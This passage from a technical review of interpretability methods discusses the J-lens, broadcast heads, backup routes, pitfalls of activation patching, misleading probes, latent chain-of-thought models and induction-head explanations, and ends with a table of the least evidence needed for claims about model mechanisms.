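Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this by averaging the model's vectors over passages that a chosen word would naturally complete. They used these vectors to replace the model's representation of Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the model's answer for the composer's nationality changed from Russian to German. Like the tuned lens, this extension sometimes shows the final answer too early.

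An informal replication on GPT-2 had less success. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at ranking the model's next token highly in all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, where its use of later positions should have helped. Using more text samples and other settings didn't change the result.

The GPT-2 result is a reason not to assume the J-lens works in small, old models, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude reasons with intermediate concepts, because the test didn't include questions that involve them. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but it was the best at finding known intermediate concepts.

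Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the method to models that process images and text. Their version has one lens for the image encoder and another for the language part of the model, and both produce words from the same vocabulary. Image tokens often greatly outnumber text tokens, so the average in the language part gives image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight.

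Huang and Wang swapped intermediate concepts in models of several families and sizes, and this redirected the models' answers to visual questions that require several steps of reasoning. Claude therefore doesn't seem to be the only model that uses such representations. The effect generally grew when they represented each concept by a larger set of related words instead of its name alone, which supports the suspicion that some failed swaps in Claude changed only part of the concept.

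### What the average hides

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examined why an average of derivatives should be informative at all. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the final vectors that follow from a middle-layer vector $h$. If $h$ has a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative equals the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

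Whether the average derivative of a function equals the slope of its best-fitting line depends on the distribution of the input. For a single number $h$ and $f(h) = h^3$, both are 3 when $h$ is a standard Gaussian. If $h$ takes only the values 1 and −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the best line has a slope of 1.

Real vectors aren't exactly Gaussian, and later layers don't respond linearly. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both sources were larger in layers further from the output. These errors could explain why the J-lens produces little but noise in roughly the first third of a network, though the concepts might instead be absent there.

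The result also has to be consistent with the poor performance of the tuned lens, a trained linear prediction. If the Gaussian condition held closely, one might expect the two lenses to agree more than they do. Part of the disagreement probably comes from their different targets, because the tuned lens predicts only the next token.

The average also doesn't show which positions influence each other. Yan and colleagues measured the influence of position $t$ on position $t'$ by the squared size of the Jacobian between them, and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total influence. Some of these pairs, which they call "short horizons", connect a position with itself or a close neighbour. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

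They then built the lens from selected pairs only and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the top ten words:

| Pairs in the average | Two-step questions | Order of operations | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.6 | 12.8 | 18.7 |
| The 20% with the most influence | 16.4 | 17.4 | 22.1 |
| Each position with itself only | 13.3 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
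| Different positions only | 16.8 | 6.2 | 15.0 |

Keeping only the most influential pairs improved the average but didn't help on two-step questions. The lens did no worse on those questions without the same-position pairs, so the help came from influence between different positions. Arithmetic showed the opposite pattern, possibly because a bridge such as "spider" forms before the end of the prompt and affects the answer through attention, while arithmetic results form at the last position, where the model uses them. This is only a hint, because the counts come from one model and don't penalise a lens for showing the concept where it plays no role.

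### Which hops assemble the spider?

The coordinate swaps changed "spider" at every position at once, so they can't show where the model assembled the concept or which hops moved it. Gurnee and colleagues did look for attention heads that carry J-space content between positions. They selected these "broadcast heads" from the weights alone, using two measures:

- **Gain** is how strongly a head's value and output matrices amplify J-lens vectors compared with random directions.
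- **Label preservation** is how reliably the head's output for one word's vector resembles that word more than any other. If the head receives "spider" and its output is closest to "spider", the score for that word is 1. If another word is closer, it is 1/2, and so on.

They ranked the middle-layer heads on both measures, scored each by the worse of its two ranks, and selected the top 1%. To be selected, a head had to both amplify J-space content and copy it faithfully.

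To find out what the broadcast heads do, the researchers set their outputs to zero at all positions and compared the result with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. In the most affected layers, 67% of the J-lens's top 25 words remained, compared with 86% for random heads. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions (2% for random heads), so ordinary text prediction was mostly unaffected.

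A second test required information to cross positions. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" throughout the user's message, and asked the model to name the thought. It normally succeeded 54% of the time, but only 9% without the broadcast heads. Removing random heads instead didn't reduce the rate. This is good evidence that the broadcast heads help carry a concept from the user's message to the answer. But the researchers inserted the concept artificially and did not report removing these heads on two-step questions, so it is uncertain whether the same heads carry the concept of a spider.

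The experiment with the Spanish passage comes closer to locating a transfer, because the swap covered only the question's tokens. The passage still represented Spanish, yet the answers followed the replacement. So when the model answered, it was relying mainly on language information already at the question's tokens, not on a fresh transfer from the passage. The paper and its appendices include no equivalent position-by-position test of the spider prompt.

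Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. Nanda distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithms. In these terms, the J-lens finds the variable "spider", and the swap shows that the model uses it. The hops that combine "animal", "spins" and "webs" belong to the algorithm. In preliminary results, Nanda's team found a possible exception in Qwen, where Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences and seemed to help the model interpret them.

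Repeating the swap at "webs" alone, one layer at a time, would narrow down where the model uses the spider representation. If the swap changes the answer to "6", but not when the researcher stops all later positions from attending to "webs", then the spider representation was available at "webs" and reached the answer through attention. If only a swap at "is" changes the answer, the model may have combined the fragments there.

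To find the hops that assemble the concept, the researcher could block attention from "animal" and "spins" to "webs" in the early layers, then check whether the J-lens still shows "spider" at "webs" and whether the model still answers "8". If "spider" disappears there but the model still answers "8", it must have another route to the answer.

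## When does a traced path give a wrong account?

The model may normally use the hops from "animal" and "spins" to "webs" even if it still answers "8" when we block them. An intervention shows how a changed network behaves, which can differ from how the intact one behaves. Probes and attention maps leave the network unchanged, but they can pick up information that has no effect on the answer.

### Backup routes

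Suppose routes A and B both bring information about the animal to the last position, and "8" leads the next-best answer by 4 points in the model's scores. The effect of a cut on this lead depends on how the model combines the routes:

| How the routes combine | Loss from cutting A | Loss from cutting B | Sum of the two | Loss from cutting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add 3 and 1 points | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
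| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The model needs both | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose routes A and B together give the model's answer a lead of 4. If either route is enough, cutting only one loses nothing, so each looks useless on its own. If the model needs both, cutting either one loses the full 4, so each seems to carry the whole answer, and the two losses add up to twice the lead. We can distinguish these cases by cutting B with A intact, then again with A already cut. The loss from cutting B rises from 0 to 4 if either route is enough, and falls from 4 to 0 if the model needs both.

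Testing pairs of components takes a lot of compute when there are many components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and testing pairs would still miss three heads that can all replace one another. Restoring one clean route at a time in a corrupted run can find backups with less compute, although it misses routes that work only in combination.

Real networks usually compensate only in part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They calculated how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's top answer, then replaced that layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than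 the lost contribution. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, since later layers may also lose an input they need.

When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. The late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less after the replacement. *The Hydra Effect* estimates that in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network, although other researchers had suspected that dropout causes such backups.

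Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the compensation into parts, using the task with "Mary" and "John". They removed heads that copy "Mary" to the last position and wrote the fall in Mary's lead as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is what the removed heads contributed directly. $R$ comes from heads that normally lower the predicted name's score and lower it less after the removal. $B$ is the change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is a small correction for the final normalisation step. When the researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 points of the lead, of which $R$ accounted for 0.32 and $B$ for 0.51.

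Repair depended strongly on model size. When the removed heads had contributed 0.5 points, Pythia-410M made up about 0.55, so Mary's lead rose slightly, while Pythia-12B made up only about 0.12. Knocking out these heads in the smaller model would therefore make them seem to do nothing, although they contributed as much as those in the larger one. Much of the early work on attention paths used GPT-2 small, which is smaller still, so we should be especially careful with cuts that had no effect there. The comparison covers one task and doesn't show whether the trend continues in today's largest models.

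The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are already active in the intact model and work against the signal that the researcher removes. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the verdict. For 68 of them, the support $E$ changed reliably with the signal, approximately along a straight line:

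$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

The signal strength $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the neurons don't distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite verdict. Suppose a component has $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -2$. In the normal run it contributes −1.5, so it opposes the verdict. At $\lambda = 0$ it contributes 0.5. A researcher who compares only these two runs may think the component switched on after the damage, although it followed the same rule in both.

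The slope was negative for 52 of the 68 components. Ahmad and colleagues had selected components connected with words about truth, so the share may be different for other components. But they also tested ten later heads in GPT-2 small on the task with "Mary" and "John", and seven followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

Layers also counteract each other without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. If one layer adds 5 points to an answer's score and the next takes away 2 in response, cutting the first layer lowers the score by only 3. No second route is making up the difference, although the smaller drop can look like the effect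 of a partial backup.

A researcher can measure what a component normally contributes by removing it while holding later components at their normal outputs, as in path patching. Testing whether the model can do without the component requires letting later components respond to its removal. Reporting both results shows how much the network compensates.

### Unnatural states

Setting a neuron to zero can introduce a new signal instead of removing the original one. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones, so that 4 is neutral. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, an activity of 0 during a true statement corresponds to $\lambda = -2$. Zeroing the neuron therefore gives later layers a signal for "false" that is twice as strong as on a normal false statement. Setting the neuron to its average activity of 4 would remove the signal.

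Noise can also put a model in an unnatural state. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares the noise used in causal tracing with swapping a key word for a similar one. In GPT-2 small, the Name Mover heads normally put 58% of their attention on the right name, "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads then attended to "John" in much the same way. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

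The type of corruption changed the result of patching. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads, which influence where the Name Mover heads attend, recovered 104% of the lost logit difference after a swap but only 49% after noise. Only the swap result suggests that restoring these heads is sufficient.

The corruption method also affects the best-known result of causal tracing. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the input with noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped in a different subject instead, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. They don't conclude that the noise result is false. On some arithmetic tasks, swaps produced the sharper peak. But taken together, the experiments are weaker evidence for a specific site than the noise experiments alone.

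The result also depends on which words the researcher corrupts. Zhang and Nanda's tests missed most of the three Name Mover heads when they corrupted only the second "John", but almost every version of the test found all three when they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John".

They recommend swaps where possible, because both prompts are then ordinary text. A patched run still mixes vectors from two prompts, and possibly no single prompt would produce that mixture. It helps to check whether the components that read the patched vector attend in their usual way. If they do, general disruption is a less likely explanation for the result.

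### The choice of measure

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and a patch raises the right answer's score lead by 2. If the lead was −1 before, the answer's probability rises from 27% to 73%. If it was −4, the probability rises only from 2% to 12%. The same change in score has more than four times as large an effect on the probability in the first case.

Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right answer, "Mary", had a probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. One head known to oppose the right name lowered it by 2.2 points, which was too little to stand out among the other heads, but measuring the logit difference did reveal it.

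The measure affects which tokens seem important. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring MLPs at different tokens of a subject's name. With swaps, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The claim that models recall facts mainly at the last token of a name is therefore weaker if it rests on probability alone.

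The logit difference doesn't change when something raises the logits of both answers equally. Zhang and Nanda see this as an advantage, because a head that raises all names equally doesn't help the model choose "Mary" over "John". But it would be a drawback in a study of how the model comes to predict a name. Reporting both measures avoids this problem and requires no extra runs.

Results from restoring a window of layers also need careful interpretation. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 MLP layers together produced peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects, so Zhang and Nanda recommend testing single layers first.

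### Patches that open an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch that replaces just one direction in a vector may work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output always equals $x$, and the third number seems to carry the input, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always 0.

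Suppose we run the network on the input 1, which gives $(1, 0, 1)$, and patch in the value from a run on the input 5 along the diagonal direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The hidden numbers become $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has fully transferred the input without changing the third number. The patch works because the first number varies with the input, the second can affect the output, and the diagonal direction links them.

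Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used optimisation to search the layer 8 MLP for a direction that carries the positions of the names in the "Mary" and "John" task. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP in their circuit. Each patch came from a prompt with the two names in reverse order, and the table shows how much it reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

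| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of a direction can't affect later computation, so removing it should make little difference if the direction really carries the information. The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect when this part was removed, and patching the whole MLP also failed to transfer the position. The direction in the residual stream passed the test. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. This is somewhat reassuring about the J-lens swaps of "spider" and "ant", which also take place there.

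Ahmad and colleagues note that researchers dispute this interpretation. In the three-number network, which direction carries the input is partly a matter of description. The effect of patching a direction there depends only on how strongly the direction varies with the input, multiplied by how strongly the output depends on it. This product is 1 for both the third number ($1 \times 1$) and the diagonal ($\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \times \tfrac{2}{\sqrt{2}}$).

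Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden numbers would swap the two directions' roles. But they argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network.

The MLP could also be described as carrying the position twice, in two parts that normally cancel out. The paper argues that this is implausible because almost every MLP between two communicating components would then need to contain such a pair. Under either description, the patch shows that a direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses it.

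### Readable but unused

Probes are simple models that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's vectors. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) give a clear example of a probe suggesting the wrong path. They trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number when it is written in another base. For the number $N = 255$, the base $B = 16$ and the digit position $D = 1$, the answer is 15, because $255 = 15 \times 16 + 15$. Three of these models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases not in their training data.

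The usual formula is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

which suggests first calculating $B^D$, then dividing, rounding down and taking a remainder. Probes seemed to confirm this. At the position of $D$, they could read $B^D$ almost perfectly in the first layer ($R^2 = 1.00$) and the quotient $N/B^D$ almost as well two layers later (0.96). The final answer was easiest to read at an output position in the last layer (0.94). But some of the intermediate quantities were nearly as readable before any training. Comparing a probe with the same probe on an untrained network is therefore a useful control.

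To find out what the output positions take from the position of $D$, Darade and Thorat patched the keys and values there from another run. The other run differed in only one of the three inputs. If this route supplied the quotient, changing any input should change the answer:

| Input that differed in the other run | Original answer | Other run's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
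| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The outputs therefore take $D$ but not the quotient from this position. Most of this transfer happens in the early layers. Accuracy stayed at 99.75% when these hops were blocked in layers 4 to 9, but fell to 35.06% when they were blocked in layers 1 to 9.

The quotient could still have reached the outputs from another position, so Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of hops that could solve the task. They found mostly separate routes for $N$, $B$ and $D$, which met only at the output positions. With about 20% of the possible hops, the models still reached 93.40% accuracy. This is good evidence against the sequence inferred from the probes, though it doesn't prove that the intact models use only these routes or show how the output positions calculate the digit. A network may not use the algorithm that seems plausible, and most of the advance predictions in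 the study of option names failed too.

### Patterns that look like reasoning steps

Some models reason in continuous vectors instead of words, repeatedly feeding their latest vector back in as the next input before they answer. Coconut and CODI are two methods of training such models. Coconut gradually replaces written reasoning steps with vectors, while CODI trains the model to reach the same internal state as when it writes the steps out. Earlier studies had found patterns in Coconut's vectors that looked like a search along several paths at once, and numbers in CODI's vectors that looked like intermediate results of a calculation.

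Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether these patterns depend on the feedback. They trained versions of GPT-2 small to follow links in a graph and to solve arithmetic word problems. One control had the same training schedule as Coconut but used fixed, learned tokens instead of feeding vectors back. It showed the same search-like pattern, and correct intermediate numbers could be read from its vectors more often than from CODI's.

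The table shows each model's accuracy, with and without the positions for these vectors or tokens:

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, positions removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, positions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with a partly shuffled training schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

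On the graph task, Coconut and CODI did just as well without the vectors. Restoring clean vectors in a corrupted run didn't help, so a backup route probably doesn't explain the first result. These results suggest that the search-like pattern contributed little to the answers.

On arithmetic, both models got much worse without the vectors, and restoring all the vectors in a corrupted run recovered more of the normal output than restoring the prompt's positions did. The vectors therefore matter for arithmetic, but they don't seem to contain an orderly list of steps, because in every model the match between a vector and the corresponding written step became much weaker as the steps went on.

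*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) tested a three-layer CODI model on a task in which each result depends on the one before. At each step, the model had to multiply the current result by the next input, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 50. From the inputs 4, 7 and 3, it should first get $4 \times 7 + 1 = 29$, then $29 \times 3 + 1 = 88$, which leaves a remainder of 38. Liang and Pan could read the intermediate result with the logit lens at all six feedback steps.

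Patching gave a different result. Liang and Pan corrupted the second input, then restored one clean vector at a time. This recovered the right answer in about 80% of cases at the first feedback step and about 70% at the second, but never at the later ones. The third input took a separate route straight to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate result.

The failure of patches at later steps doesn't show that the model ignores those steps, because each patch left the vectors at earlier steps corrupted. In a knockout experiment, the researchers blocked the answer's attention to every step but one. Access to any one of the first four steps was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The third and fourth steps can therefore supply the intermediate result, even though patching either one alone has no effect.

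On chains of four or more calculations, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Liang and Pan explain this by the arithmetic, in which each result is a remainder after division by 50. Multiplying by 10, for example, gives a result that depends only on the previous one's remainder after division by 5, so the model can ignore much of what came before. When they replaced 50 with a prime number, multiplying by any nonzero input preserved all the information. Accuracy then fell, and the readable intermediate results mostly disappeared. A readable intermediate result just before the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model worked through the whole chain.

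### A simpler explanation

A simple copying mechanism can look like something more elaborate, just as a factual shortcut can look like two-step reasoning. Park and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a random walk on a grid of 16 words, in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. Given enough text, the model predicted valid next words, and its vectors for the words formed a similar grid. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid and that this lets it predict valid next words.

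*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts) offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, an induction head can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. This is always a valid step because the two words must be neighbours on the grid, so the model doesn't need a map of it.

To test this, the researchers removed heads from Llama 3.1 8B and measured the total probability that the model gave to valid next words:

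| Heads removed | Probability of a valid next word |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

The induction heads depend on the previous-token heads, which move information from each token to the next. This movement could also explain the grid. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's average vector becomes a mixture of the word and its neighbours. The researchers imitated this with random vectors $e_i$:

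$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} e_j$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The random vectors are almost unrelated before the mixing. Afterwards, two neighbouring words in the middle of the grid have a cosine similarity of about 0.4, because each vector contains a quarter of the other word's original vector. Two diagonally adjacent words in the middle have a similarity of only about 0.1. A two-dimensional plot of the mixed vectors shows a clear grid.

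When the researchers removed the induction heads, accuracy fell sharply but the grid remained, so the grid alone is not enough to do the task. Removing the previous-token heads damaged both the grid and accuracy, so this doesn't show whether the grid itself helps. A stronger test would remove the grid pattern from the vectors and leave the heads intact.

The explanation is incomplete in two other ways. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. And without its top induction heads, the model still gives valid next words a higher probability than the roughly 0.20 they would get from an even choice among the 16 words. Even so, induction explains most of the model's accuracy, and researchers already know this mechanism from other tasks.

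### The least evidence for each claim

The table covers positive claims. To claim that a model doesn't need a transfer, a researcher should also block the transfer and its most likely backup routes at the same time.

| Claim | Least evidence | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| "This transfer is needed" | Blocking it does more damage than blocking similar transfers, and replacing its content from a matched prompt also changes the answer | A high attention weight |
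| "It carries X" | Content from a run that differs only in X changes the answer as predicted, while content from runs that differ in other ways does not | A probe that reads X at the source |
| "X is computed before Y" | Changing X also changes Y, and changes to X stop affecting the answer at an earlier layer than changes to Y | X becoming readable before Y |
| "The model reasons in steps" | Replacing each intermediate result produces the answer that fits the replacement, on problems where the researcher has tested for shortcuts | Correct answers, or readable steps in the expected order |
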